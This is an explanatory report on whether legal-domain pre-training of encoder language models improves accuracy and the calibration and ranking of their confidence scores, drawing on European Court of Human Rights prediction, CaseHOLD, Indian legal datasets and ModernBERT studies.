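# Domain-specific and general pre-training: effects on the calibration and reliability of legal language models

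## Pre-training, confidence and how calibration is measured

Domain-specific pre-training means training a language model on text from one field, such as law or medicine, before adapting it to a particular task in that field. General pre-training, the usual alternative, uses broad text such as books, Wikipedia and web pages. Developers specialise models mainly to improve accuracy. Judgments and contracts contain words and phrases that are rare elsewhere, so a model trained on many such documents should classify legal texts better. Several such legal models exist, trained on different collections of text. Fewer researchers have studied whether these models' confidence scores are also more reliable, meaning that high scores go with right answers and low scores with wrong ones.

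Specialist pre-training may improve accuracy without improving calibration. Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models*, a study of biomedical text classifiers, note that specialist training tends to concentrate probability on a single answer, whereas a good estimate of uncertainty leaves some probability on every answer that remains possible. A specialist model could therefore be right more often but give less warning when it is wrong. However, a model familiar with a field's language should be less likely to misjudge a text merely because its wording is unusual. Most of the direct evidence comes from classifiers of cases before the European Court of Human Rights, with comparisons from biomedicine and from large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

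### From raw text to a probability

Most of the models in these studies are encoders, language models that turn a text into numbers (768 in the common "base" size) rather than writing replies as a chatbot does. A small added layer then uses these numbers to classify the text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the best-known encoder, BERT, in two stages that later work has largely kept.

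The first stage, pre-training, needs no human labelling. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Word Representation Models* (2020) describes it, the training program hides 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in a very large body of text, then adjusts the model's parameters so that the model assigns higher probability to the hidden tokens. For example, given "The applicant lodged an ___ with the Court of Cassation", a model that has learned from earlier text should assign a higher probability to "appeal" than to "umbrella". BERT was pre-trained on a collection of books and the English Wikipedia.

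The second stage is fine-tuning. The developer attaches a new output layer to the encoder and trains the whole on labelled examples of the task, usually a few thousand of them. For a yes-or-no question the layer multiplies each of the encoder's numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum, z, is the logit. A fixed function, the sigmoid, then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

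p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −3 gives 0.05. When exactly one of several classes is correct, the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. It raises e to the power of each class's logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The calculation of p ensures only that it lies between 0 and 1, although people usually read it as a probability. Whether answers with p = 0.9 are right nine times in ten depends on the training and on the cases the model is later given.

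### Ways to specialise an encoder

The cheapest way to build a legal encoder is to take a general one and continue the gap-filling exercise on legal text. The model keeps what it learned from books and Wikipedia, and the new text shifts its predictions. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of seven English legal datasets, lists the kinds of wording that distinguish legal text. An "executed" contract is one that is signed and in effect, and a "party" is a legal entity. Words such as "herein" are rare elsewhere, and some terms, such as "promissory estoppel", hardly occur in general text.

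Further pre-training does not normally change the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which the model splits every text. BERT's vocabulary has about 32,000 entries. A vocabulary built from general text tends to split a rare legal term into fragments with no legal meaning of their own, and the model has to work out the term's meaning from them. The remedy is to pre-train from scratch, with random starting parameters and a vocabulary built from the field's own documents. Legal-BERT, an encoder, was pre-trained this way on legislation, court cases and contracts. The drawback is that the model must learn English from the specialist text alone, which is a smaller corpus. Legal-BERT had 12 gigabytes of text, against 160 for RoBERTa, a general encoder of similar size.

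The narrowest option is to pre-train on the task corpus, meaning documents from the same dataset or court that the model will work on. This gives a very close match in style and subject, but the model can also learn peculiarities of those documents before fine-tuning begins. In practice the options differ by degree, because the target court's judgments can make up a large share of a legal corpus, a small share or none of it.

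### The human rights task

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) turned the court's public database into a prediction task. A model takes the facts of a case, paragraph by paragraph, and predicts which Convention articles the state violated, if any. The dataset has about 11,500 cases, and the possible answers are all 66 articles and protocols, though 45 never occur in the training cases.

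The LexGLUE version, now the standard one, keeps only ten articles, leaving out those that a state cannot violate, that rarely come up, or that concern procedure rather than the facts. It holds about 11,000 cases split by date, with 9,000 from 2001–2016 for training, 1,000 from 2016–2017 for development (choosing settings) and 1,000 from 2017–2019 for testing. Splitting by date imitates real use, in which a system handles cases later than those it was trained on. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses the dataset.

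One training example concerns an association that published a book on the Basque Country in four languages in 1987. The following spring the French interior ministry banned all four versions as a threat to public order, and border police turned back more than two thousand copies. The correct labels are the right to a fair trial and freedom of expression, which the model has to predict from the facts alone. It makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of ten articles, using one sigmoid per article, so it can predict any combination of them, including none.

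A "no" label for an article can mean that the Court rejected a complaint or that nobody made one. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) reproduces a Slovak case about a woman born with Down syndrome and a damaged heart and lungs. The Court found violations of Articles 2 and 6 but not of Articles 8 and 14, and the case included no complaints under the remaining articles. Researchers therefore also run two variants of the task. In one, the model predicts which articles the applicant invoked, which is close to sorting cases by topic. In the other, the model receives the invoked articles as an extra input and predicts which of them the state violated.

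The average training case in the 2019 collection of human rights cases ran to about 2,400 words, but BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. LexGLUE therefore passes each paragraph through the encoder separately, up to 64 paragraphs of 128 tokens each. A small second network relates the paragraphs to one another, and a final step merges them into one vector for the whole case. On the development cases, this scored about ten points higher than a BERT that cut off the text at its length limit. The second network is untrained when fine-tuning begins, so any benefit from legal pre-training is limited to how the model reads individual paragraphs.

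The task also makes models look somewhat better than they are. Court staff draft the facts section during the proceedings and do not finalise it until the judges have decided, so the wording may reflect the outcome. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the cases without a violation in the 2019 collection and in 17% of those with one. The cause was a stock opening sentence about the applicant's lawyer, which the Court's staff use in complaints it declares inadmissible. LexGLUE contains only admissible cases and so avoids this problem, but the same study found other words there that help prediction without having any legal bearing. A classifier can therefore be both correct and confident for legally irrelevant reasons.

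### What a confident mistake costs

A human rights organisation might use such a classifier to sort incoming complaints. When the program abstains, meaning it withholds a prediction because its confidence is low, a lawyer reads the file. This takes an hour or so, but someone would have had to do it anyway without the program. When the program gives a wrong answer with low confidence, a lawyer who looks at the score will probably check it. A wrong answer with high confidence does the most harm, because nobody has a reason to open the file and the applicant may lose a valid claim. Similar errors can occur in medicine. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a model that ranks patients for transplants. If it ignores its own uncertainty, organs may go to the wrong people.

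A confidence score can help decide whether a human should review a model's answer. Suppose an unnoticed error costs 20 times as much as a review. If the answer is right with probability q, accepting it without review costs on average 20 × (1 − q) times as much as reviewing it, so accepting is cheaper only when q is above 0.95. If the model states a confidence of 0.95 or more on a batch of cases but is right on only 80% of them, accepting those answers costs on average four times as much as reviewing them. The model is overconfident, meaning that its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

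An organisation might instead have a fixed budget, such as enough lawyers to read 30% of the files. It then needs the model's confidence to rank the files so that the lawyers read the 30% where the model is most likely to be wrong. This requires good confidence ranking, meaning that correct answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the absolute values. The earlier situation requires calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A model can have either property without the other.

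Confidence here means the model's confidence in the answer it gives, whether yes or no. If the human rights model gives p = 0.05 for a violation of Article 9, freedom of religion, its answer is "not violated" and its confidence is 0.95. The most direct evidence available is the comparison of encoders on this dataset by Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*. They treat each article in this way as a separate yes-or-no problem and then average over the articles. They used 14 articles, whereas LexGLUE has ten, and they state that they do not advocate using such models in courts.

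### Calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work adopts. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, the answers to which it gives confidence p are right with probability p. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. No finite test set can check this for every possible value, so the usual measure sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

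ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, |Bₘ| is how many there are, N is the total, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. Lower is better, and 0 means that accuracy equals confidence in every bin. Authors write ECE as a fraction or as a percentage, so 0.05 and 5% are the same value.

Guo and colleagues measured ECE, with 15 bins, for image and document classifiers of the time. Most values fell between 4% and 10%, and the highest, for a 110-layer image network, was 16.5%. They also found that a newer network was more accurate than a much older and smaller one, but more overconfident. Guo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training objective, the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Once a network classifies nearly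 all its training examples correctly, it can lower this penalty further only by raising its confidence, which training pushes it to do. In one run, the negative log-likelihood on unseen images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became less well calibrated as it became more accurate.

That account is also relevant to fine-tuned encoders, since they are large networks that learn from a few thousand examples. However, calibration does not always worsen with size. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, cite theoretical results in which it first worsens and then improves, or the reverse, as models grow relative to their data. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, found that recent large language models are still both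 overconfident and underconfident.

### Ranking, coverage and risk

Measures of ranking start from the abstention rule. Choose a threshold, answer every case whose confidence exceeds it and pass the rest to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

risk = errors among the answered cases / cases answered

A high threshold gives low coverage and, if the ranking is any good, low risk. Lowering it step by step traces a curve of risk against coverage, and the area under that curve, AURCC (some papers write AURC), sums up the error left as the model answers more cases. For N test cases one can compute it as an average. Sort the cases from most to least confident, let Rₖ be the risk when the model answers only the top k, and take

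AURCC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Lower is better. Researchers call the whole approach selective prediction.

AURCC mixes two things, the quality of the ranking and the accuracy of the classifier underneath. Refinement isolates the ranking. Pair every correct answer with every wrong one and count the pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher confidence:

refinement = reversed pairs / (c × (N − c))

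where c is the number of correct answers, so that the denominator is the number of such pairs. A score of 0 is perfect, 0.5 is what random scores would give and 1 is the worst possible order. Santosh and colleagues take this measure from a 2023 paper by Gu and Hopkins. They also report an older version, the reversed pair proportion, which divides by N² and is therefore harder to compare between models of different accuracy.

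These measures can give different results even on ten cases. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question about ten cases, and each gets seven right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer, while Model B assigns 0.8 to its seven correct answers and 0.6 to its three wrong ones.

Model A's predictions all fall in one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.7, so its ECE is 0. Model B's predictions fall in two bins. The upper bin holds 70% of the cases, with an accuracy of 1.0 and an average confidence of 0.8, a gap of 0.2. The lower bin holds the other 30%, with an accuracy of 0 and an average confidence of 0.6, a gap of 0.6. Model B's ECE is therefore 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, a very poor score.

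Yet Model B is more useful if a lawyer can read three of the ten cases, because all its errors are in the three cases with the lowest confidence. Without those cases the risk is zero. Adding them back one at a time raises it to 1/8, then 2/9, then 3/10, which gives an AURCC of about 0.065. Model A gives the lawyer no basis for choosing which cases to read, so any three are a random draw. Its expected risk stays at 0.3 at every coverage, and its expected AURCC is 0.30.

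| Measure | Model A (0.7 throughout) | Model B (0.8 if right, 0.6 if wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.32 |
| Expected risk after dropping three cases | 0.3 | 0 |
| AURCC | 0.30 | 0.065 |
| Refinement | 0.5 | 0 |

Model A's refinement of 0.5 depends on counting each tie as half a reversal. The formula in Santosh and colleagues' paper counts only strict reversals, so read literally it would give a perfect 0 to a model with the same confidence everywhere. Counting ties as half is a sensible fix, and *Active Learning Over Multiple Domains in Natural Language Tasks* (2022) does the same for Kendall's tau, the rank statistic from which refinement is derived. Ties are uncommon in real models, whose probabilities run to many decimals, but they do occur when many of a model's confidence values are very close to 1.

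ECE has a weakness too, because its value depends on the number of bins. Model B's average confidence over all ten cases is 0.74, only 0.04 above its accuracy. With a single bin, its ECE would be 0.04, because its underconfidence in right answers offsets its overconfidence in wrong ones. Papers also use different numbers of bins. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, uses ten, where Guo and colleagues used 15. This alone makes it risky to compare ECE values across papers.

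Researchers disagree about which ranking measure to trust. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019), which first proposed the area under the curve as a score, argues that it is the only reliable choice when the underlying classifiers differ, because reporting accuracy and ranking quality separately does not show which system leaves the fewest errors. Gu and Hopkins object that the area rewards accuracy as well as good confidence. Two more toy models show that both points are correct. The first gets five of ten cases right and ranks all five above its errors, which gives an AURCC of 0.18 and a refinement of 0. The second gets nine right but ranks at random, which gives an AURCC of 0.10 and a refinement of 0.5. A buyer should prefer the second model. Refinement is the better measure of whether a kind of pre-training improves confidence, since a more accurate encoder can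 have a better AURCC even if its confidence scores are no better at identifying its errors.

The choice of area-type score can change how methods rank. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) compared 13 ways of scoring confidence and found that replacing AURC with a corrected version changed the top three on five of six datasets. A small difference in one such score is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

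### Temperature scaling

Developers can often correct calibration error quickly after training. Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the sigmoid or softmax. A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards the middle, and one below 1 pushes them towards the extremes. The developer freezes the model and picks the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples that were not used in training. Fitting this one parameter takes a fraction of a second.

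A yes-or-no classifier that gives confidence 0.9 to all ten of the earlier cases and gets seven right has an ECE of 0.2. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.20, and one of 0.7 to a logit of 0.85, so a temperature of 2.20 / 0.85, or about 2.6, turns every 0.9 into 0.7 and brings the ECE to 0. The classifier is then identical to Model A, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which files to read.

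This holds for all yes-or-no classifiers. Their confidence depends only on the logit's distance from zero, and dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change the order of cases by confidence. The answers, AURCC and refinement therefore stay the same. With three or more classes, the answers still don't change, but the order of cases can, because confidence then also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The human rights task consists of ten yes-or-no questions, so for each article temperature scaling changes ECE but not the answers, AURCC or refinement.

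Temperature scaling does not always eliminate ECE. For Model B, the best-fitting temperature is about 0.58. It raises confidence to 0.92 on the right answers but also to 0.67 on the wrong ones, and ECE falls only from 0.32 to 0.26. No temperature can push confidence in a yes-or-no answer below 0.5, but Model B's lower-confidence answers are all wrong. The method did much better in Guo and colleagues' tests on real classifiers, whose errors are less regular. It cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% and that of a news-topic classifier from 8.0% to 4.1%. It made no improvement on a second news dataset, where ECE was already 0.85%.

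Platt scaling is more flexible than temperature scaling. It multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, and the added number can change the answer by moving a case across the 0.5 line. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method in this linear family that never changes the answer. They also describe a failure that matters for rare labels. If the model makes no mistakes on the examples used for fitting, the best temperature is zero, and scaling drives every confidence to 100%. This creates overconfidence if the sample was just too small to contain a mistake. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that scaling can't raise confidence.

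The method also assumes that the examples used for fitting resemble the cases it is later applied to. In the human rights data, the natural choice for fitting is the development set, which dates from 2016–2017, while the test cases run to 2019. Any change over time in the kinds of cases that reach the Court would weaken the correction.

A difference in ECE between a legal and a general encoder may vanish once each has its own temperature. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends looking at calibration after scaling, because a general tendency to over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between models. A difference in refinement on a yes-or-no task remains after scaling. It is better evidence of what pre-training has done to the model, and it is harder to fix afterwards.

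### When papers say "calibration"

Legal studies sometimes mix up these measures. Santosh and colleagues report in their abstract that a diverse yet legal corpus matters "for better calibration", but they evaluated their models on AURCC, reversed pairs and refinement, along with macro-F1 for accuracy. ECE appears only as an extra term in one of the training objectives. Their literature review correctly describes calibration as concerning the overall level of confidence, and selective prediction as concerning relative confidence among examples. Their finding is therefore about ranking and abstention, and it leaves open whether predictions that a legal encoder makes with 0.9 confidence are correct nine times in ten.

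*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) compared measures of ranking, calibration and selective prediction on classifiers in five languages. The calibration measures largely agreed with one another, as did the ranking measures, but the selective-prediction measures disagreed with each other and varied across languages. The value of a claim that a model is "better calibrated" depends on the measure used.

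### Rare labels

All of these scores can look excellent for a model that has learned nothing. Santosh and colleagues (2022) counted the violations in the 9,000 LexGLUE training cases. The Court found a violation of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, in about 52% of them, and of Article 9, which protects religious freedom, in about 0.45%, or some 40 cases. A program that always answers "not violated" for Article 9 never finds a violation, but it is right 99.5% of the time. If it attaches a confidence of 0.995 to each answer, its ECE is practically 0 and its AURCC is below 0.005.

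The F1 score catches this. For one article it is

F1 = TP / (TP + ½ (FP + FN))

where TP counts the violations the model found, FP its false alarms and FN the violations it missed. Correct "no" answers do not enter the formula. A model that never says "yes" has no true positives, so its F1 is 0 however high its accuracy. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the articles, so that Article 9 counts as much as Article 6. Over the ten articles together, a program that always says "no" would be right on 88% of its decisions in the training cases, with an F1 of 0 on every article.

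F1 does not count cases where a model correctly predicts no violation, so LexGLUE adds "no violation" as an eleventh label. Because this label is correct in 11.5% of cases, a program that always predicts no violation gets a macro-F1 of about 2 out of 100.

The same problem occurs in the 2019 study. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras trained models to predict violations and also how important the Court considers a case, on a scale from 1 to 4. More than half of the cases have the least important grade. A baseline that gave every case this grade had a lower average error than any trained model, but the researchers called it "practically useless" because it could not tell landmark cases from routine ones.

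Rare labels also make refinement unstable. At the training rate, the 1,000 test cases would contain four or five violations of Article 9. A model that misses all of them and raises no false alarms makes four or five errors on that article, and its refinement depends on where those cases rank by confidence. Moving one of them from the bottom to the top of the ranking changes the score by 0.2 or more. If the model makes no errors, the denominator is zero and refinement is undefined. An average over articles gives the Article 9 score the same weight as the Article 6 score, which is based on hundreds of violations.

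## What legal pre-training adds to accuracy

AURCC depends on both accuracy and the quality of a model's confidence estimates, so any comparison of confidence has to start from the accuracy gain from legal pre-training. That gain is between zero and three F1 points out of 100 on many legal tasks, and larger on a few hard tasks whose language closely resembles the pre-training text.

### Legal-BERT and a well-tuned baseline

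Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020), in *LEGAL-BERT*, collected about 12 GB of English legal text from six sources.

| Source | Documents | Size (GB) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US contracts | 76,366 | 3.9 | 34.0% |
| US court cases | 164,141 | 3.2 | 27.8% |
| EU legislation | 61,826 | 1.9 | 16.5% |
| UK legislation | 19,867 | 1.4 | 12.2% |
| European Court of Justice cases | 19,867 | 0.6 | 5.2% |
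| European Court of Human Rights cases | 12,554 | 0.5 | 4.3% |

American text makes up more than 60% of the corpus. Human rights cases are the smallest part, but they come from the same public database as the prediction task and may include some of its test cases.

The researchers pre-trained the original BERT on this text for up to 500,000 further steps, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters after a batch of text. They also used the text to pre-train an encoder of the same size from scratch for a million steps, with a new legal vocabulary. Some runs of further pre-training used only one part of the corpus. BERT adapted faster and better to a single part, especially human rights cases or US contracts, than to the whole mixture. No version of further pre-training was best on every task, so for each task they kept the one that did best on the development data.

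The legal encoders outperformed plain BERT on three datasets. The gain was 0.2 points for assigning subject labels to EU laws. On human rights cases, it was 0.8 points for predicting whether the Court found any violation and 2.5 points for the harder task of predicting which articles the state had violated. For picking out details such as names and dates in US contracts, the gain ranged from 1.1 points on lease details to 1.8 on contract headers.

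These gains are modest partly because Chalkidis and colleagues tuned plain BERT as carefully as the legal models. BERT's developers had recommended trying four learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters), two batch sizes, and three or four passes through the training examples, and most later researchers kept to those 16 combinations. Chalkidis and colleagues found that some models were still underfitting after four passes. They added a lower learning rate, smaller batches and stronger regularisation (a guard against memorising the examples), and trained until the error on development data stopped falling. On most tasks this wider search alone improved plain BERT substantially.

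A researcher who tunes a new legal model widely but runs BERT with the recommended settings will credit the pre-training text with an improvement that came from the tuning. When the gain is a point or two, the extra tuning can account for all of it. The 2020 comparison avoids this problem, but it still slightly favours legal pre-training because it tested several legal variants against one plain BERT.

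### CaseHOLD and the domain specificity score

Such small gains were surprising because lawyers consider legal language distinctive. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, suspected that the existing tasks were too easy or too unlike the pre-training text. They built a harder one, CaseHOLD, from the way American judges cite earlier cases. A citation often ends with a short summary in brackets that begins with "holding". A holding is the legal rule that a court applied to the facts of a case. The researchers removed the summary from the passage and asked the model to choose it from five candidates. The four wrong candidates are real holdings from other cases, chosen because they share many words with the right one. The dataset has 53,137 such questions. A law student answered 94% of a pilot version correctly, while a simple neural network without pre-training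 reached an F1 of 40.

Zheng and colleagues compared four encoders with the same architecture. The first was the original BERT, pre-trained for a million steps. The second, "BERT (double)", had a further million steps on Wikipedia, and the third had a further million on 3.4 million US court decisions instead. The fourth was pre-trained only on those decisions, for two million steps, and had its own legal vocabulary. They called both legal models Legal-BERT, but later papers use the name CaseLawBERT, which avoids confusion with the 2020 model of the same name.

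They also ran two existing tasks. In Overruling, the model decides whether a sentence overrules an earlier case. In Terms of Service, it decides whether a clause in an online consumer contract is potentially unfair. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Task | Domain specificity | BERT | BERT (double) | CaseLawBERT, further pre-training | CaseLawBERT, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of Service | −0.085 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
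| Overruling | −0.028 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.4 |
| CaseHOLD | 0.084 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 68.0 | 69.5 |

On CaseHOLD, pre-training on legal text added 5.7 points over BERT (double), which had the same number of steps but spent the extra ones on Wikipedia. Using a legal vocabulary as well raised the gain to 7.2 points. Overruling left little room for improvement, since judges tend to use explicit words such as "overrule" or "disapprove" and even the simple network scored 91. On Terms of Service, further legal pre-training seems to add 2.8 points over the original BERT, but the resulting model scored 2.3 points below BERT (double). The extra Wikipedia steps were therefore a necessary control.

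The domain specificity score is a way to estimate in advance whether legal pre-training will help. For each example of a task, the researchers run BERT and the further-trained CaseLawBERT before any fine-tuning, and record the loss, here the negative log-likelihood of the right answer. The score is the average difference:

DS = (1/n) × Σᵢ [loss of BERT on example i − loss of CaseLawBERT on example i]

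A positive score means that legal pre-training has already made the right answers more probable. The differences are small. A score of 0.084 means the probability of the right answer rose by about 9%, for example from 0.20 to 0.218.

The score ranks the three tasks in the same order as CaseLawBERT's gains over BERT (double), which were −2.3, 0.5 and 5.7 points. With only three tasks, a meaningless score would produce the right order one time in six. A second test, within CaseHOLD, gave weaker support. Giving more weight to questions with higher scores raised the gain only from 5.9 to 6.7 points. The researchers explain that questions in one dataset differ too little in specificity to show a larger effect.

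The score requires an existing legal encoder, so it can help a developer decide whether to use one on a new task but not whether to build the first one. The loss also depends partly on the output layer's starting values, because that layer has learned nothing about the task before fine-tuning.

With a single training example, CaseLawBERT was 17.6 points ahead of BERT (double) on CaseHOLD, and the lead shrank as the training set grew. An advantage with few labelled examples is useful in law, where labelling requires lawyers and is expensive.

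Specialising the encoder introduced errors as well as removing them. On the CaseHOLD test questions, CaseLawBERT and BERT (double) were both right 55% of the time and both wrong 25% of the time. CaseLawBERT alone was right on 13%, and BERT (double) alone on 7%. F1 does not show whether CaseLawBERT was less confident on the new errors. Zheng and colleagues add that part of the gain may come from remembered case names. They kept the decisions behind the questions out of the pre-training text, but other decisions in that text may cite the same cases for the same holdings.

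### Arguments in human rights decisions

*Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (Habernal, Faber and colleagues, 2023) uses the full legal reasoning of the human rights court rather than the facts of its cases. Six law students marked 15,205 arguments in 373 decisions. A model then had to label every word with the type of argument it belongs to, such as a reference to precedent or a test of proportionality, and with the party making the argument. The paper compares Legal-BERT with RoBERTa-Large, a general encoder about three times its size, and with a version of RoBERTa-Large further pre-trained on 1.4 GB of European legal text, mostly decisions of the same court. The table gives macro-F1 on the 37 test decisions.

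| Encoder | Argument type | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Legal-BERT | 37.4 | 91.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large, 13,000 further legal steps | 41.3 | 91.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large, 15,000 further legal steps | 43.1 | 91.4 |

Identifying the party is easy, and all four models scored within one point of each other. On argument types, the general encoder beat the legal one, and further legal pre-training then raised scores by up to four points.

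The researchers ran each model only once, so it is hard to know how much of the differences in score is due to chance. The last 2,000 steps of legal pre-training raised the score by 1.8 points on the test decisions but lowered it by 0.1 on the development decisions. The gap between Legal-BERT and RoBERTa-Large is also 1.8 points on the test decisions and only 0.7 on the development decisions, so it could easily be noise. Macro-F1 adds to the uncertainty because several labels occur only a few times in the test set.

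### Indian law

Most early legal encoders were trained on American and European text. Paul and Goyal (2022), in *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, tested whether these encoders also work on Indian legal text, where judgments contain local words such as "lathi" (a stick) and many scanning errors. They collected 27 GB of Indian court cases and statutes and trained Legal-BERT on this text for 300,000 more steps to create InLegalBERT. They compared it with older encoders on five datasets. The table gives macro-F1.

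| Task | BERT | Legal-BERT | CaseLawBERT | InLegalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian criminal cases: relevant statutes | 59.1 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 64.6 |
| Indian judgments: role of each sentence | 64.4 | 67.3 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Indian appeals: outcome | 71.1 | 78.2 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| Human rights cases: articles allegedly violated | 73.0 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 75.9 |
| UK judgments: role of each sentence | 59.5 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 61.5 |

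Pre-training on foreign legal text helped considerably on the Indian datasets. Legal-BERT gained 3 to 7 points over BERT, and CaseLawBERT gained 4 to 11, although neither had Indian cases in its pre-training corpus. The largest gains came on appeals, where the model reads the closing part of the judgment with the decision removed. Most of that text is the judges' own reasoning, which may resemble American opinions more than a plain account of the facts does.

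Legal pre-training added little to accuracy elsewhere. CaseLawBERT, trained on American decisions, was no better than BERT on the human rights cases and almost the same on the UK judgments. Legal-BERT, whose corpus includes human rights decisions, gained 2.1 points on the human rights cases but only 0.5 on the UK judgments.

A simpler method can also outperform pre-training of any kind when labelled data is scarce. The dataset for classifying the roles of sentences in Indian judgments has only 50 documents. An older system, with a much shallower text encoder trained on decisions of India's Supreme Court, scored 82.1 on it, 13 points above InLegalBERT. Paul and Goyal suspect that 50 documents are too few to fine-tune a large encoder.

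They also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss on hidden words, so lower values mean better predictions. On Indian text, BERT scored 25.8, CaseLawBERT 11.2 and Legal-BERT 7.1, but CaseLawBERT did better than Legal-BERT on all three Indian tasks. An encoder with low perplexity predicts legal wording well, but perplexity is a poor guide to which of two legal encoders will classify better.

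### Legal encoders and the new general ones

A general encoder trained on far more text than BERT, which dates from 2018, might no longer need legal pre-training. ModernBERT, released in 2024, was trained on two trillion tokens, roughly 500 times as many as BERT, and accepts up to 8,192 tokens at once instead of 512. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (Stammbach, 2026) tested ModernBERT with and without further pre-training on 8.3 million US court opinions, about 13 billion words. It also tested a third version trained from scratch on the opinions alone, with a legal vocabulary.

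The tasks were to sort Supreme Court opinions into 14 subject areas, answer CaseHOLD questions, and find the passage a judge went on to cite. The first two rows for each model size give micro-F1, which pools all decisions instead of averaging over classes. The third row gives the percentage of searches with the right passage among the top ten results.

| Task | General ModernBERT | Legal, from scratch | Legal, further pre-training |
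|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court subjects, base size | 65.3 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| CaseHOLD, base size | 74.8 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Citation search, base size | 70.6 | 72.2 | 71.5 |
| Supreme Court subjects, large size | 68.6 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| CaseHOLD, large size | 76.9 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Citation search, large size | 73.9 | 73.4 | 74.8 |

Further legal pre-training still helped in every row, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Stammbach found all of these gains statistically significant except the one for the large model on Supreme Court subjects. The base-sized general ModernBERT was trained on two trillion tokens, 500 times as much text as BERT, but was also 0.6 points behind the best older encoder on both classification tasks, so the additional general text did not replace legal text.

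Training from scratch, which had worked best in 2021, did worse on classification. Exactly how much worse is uncertain, because the published scores for Supreme Court subjects are identical for the base and large models trained from scratch, down to the margins of error. That may be a copying mistake, but the large model trained from scratch also did worse on CaseHOLD. In citation search, which depends more on exact terms, the small model trained from scratch was the best of its size.

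Similar studies in other languages give less evidence about accuracy. In *Domain adaptation of Russian ModernBERT for long legal documents*, Litvak, Gvozdetsky and colleagues (2026) further pre-trained a Russian version of ModernBERT on 304,382 legislative documents. Its average loss on hidden words in court decisions fell from 0.515 to 0.449. But its F1 at finding legal entities was 99.82, against 99.85 for the general model. That task could not have shown a difference between them, because 99.95% of the test entities appeared in the training examples with the same wording and label. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) adapted ModernBERT and Llama 3.1, a general large language model, to Czech law with 300,511 court decisions. Their best models reached an F1 of 82.6 at detecting paragraphs that contain arguments, but that score reflects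 the tuning and the choice of model as well as the pre-training on Czech text.

### Corpus, steps, size, architecture and vocabulary

Most comparisons of a legal encoder with a general one change several things at once, and the number of training steps is the easiest to overlook. Further pre-training adds steps as well as new text, and BERT improves with more steps on any text. Zheng and colleagues warn that some well-known gains in biomedicine may be partly due to this, because the BERT baseline had one million steps and the biomedical model about two million. The general model can also have more steps. Legal-BERT lost to RoBERTa-Large on argument types, but RoBERTa-Large had 16 times as many steps after accounting for batch size. Paul and Goyal also pre-trained an Indian encoder from scratch, and it usually did worse than InLegalBERT. It had 700,000 steps, against 1.3 million for InLegalBERT,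 because those 700,000 took about 50 days on their single graphics card.

Training from scratch can fail when computing power is limited. Habernal and colleagues tried it with 43 GB of American case law, but the loss stopped falling after about 5,000 steps. They had enough computing power for only 20,000 of the 90,000 steps they had planned, and they suspect the learning rate was too high.

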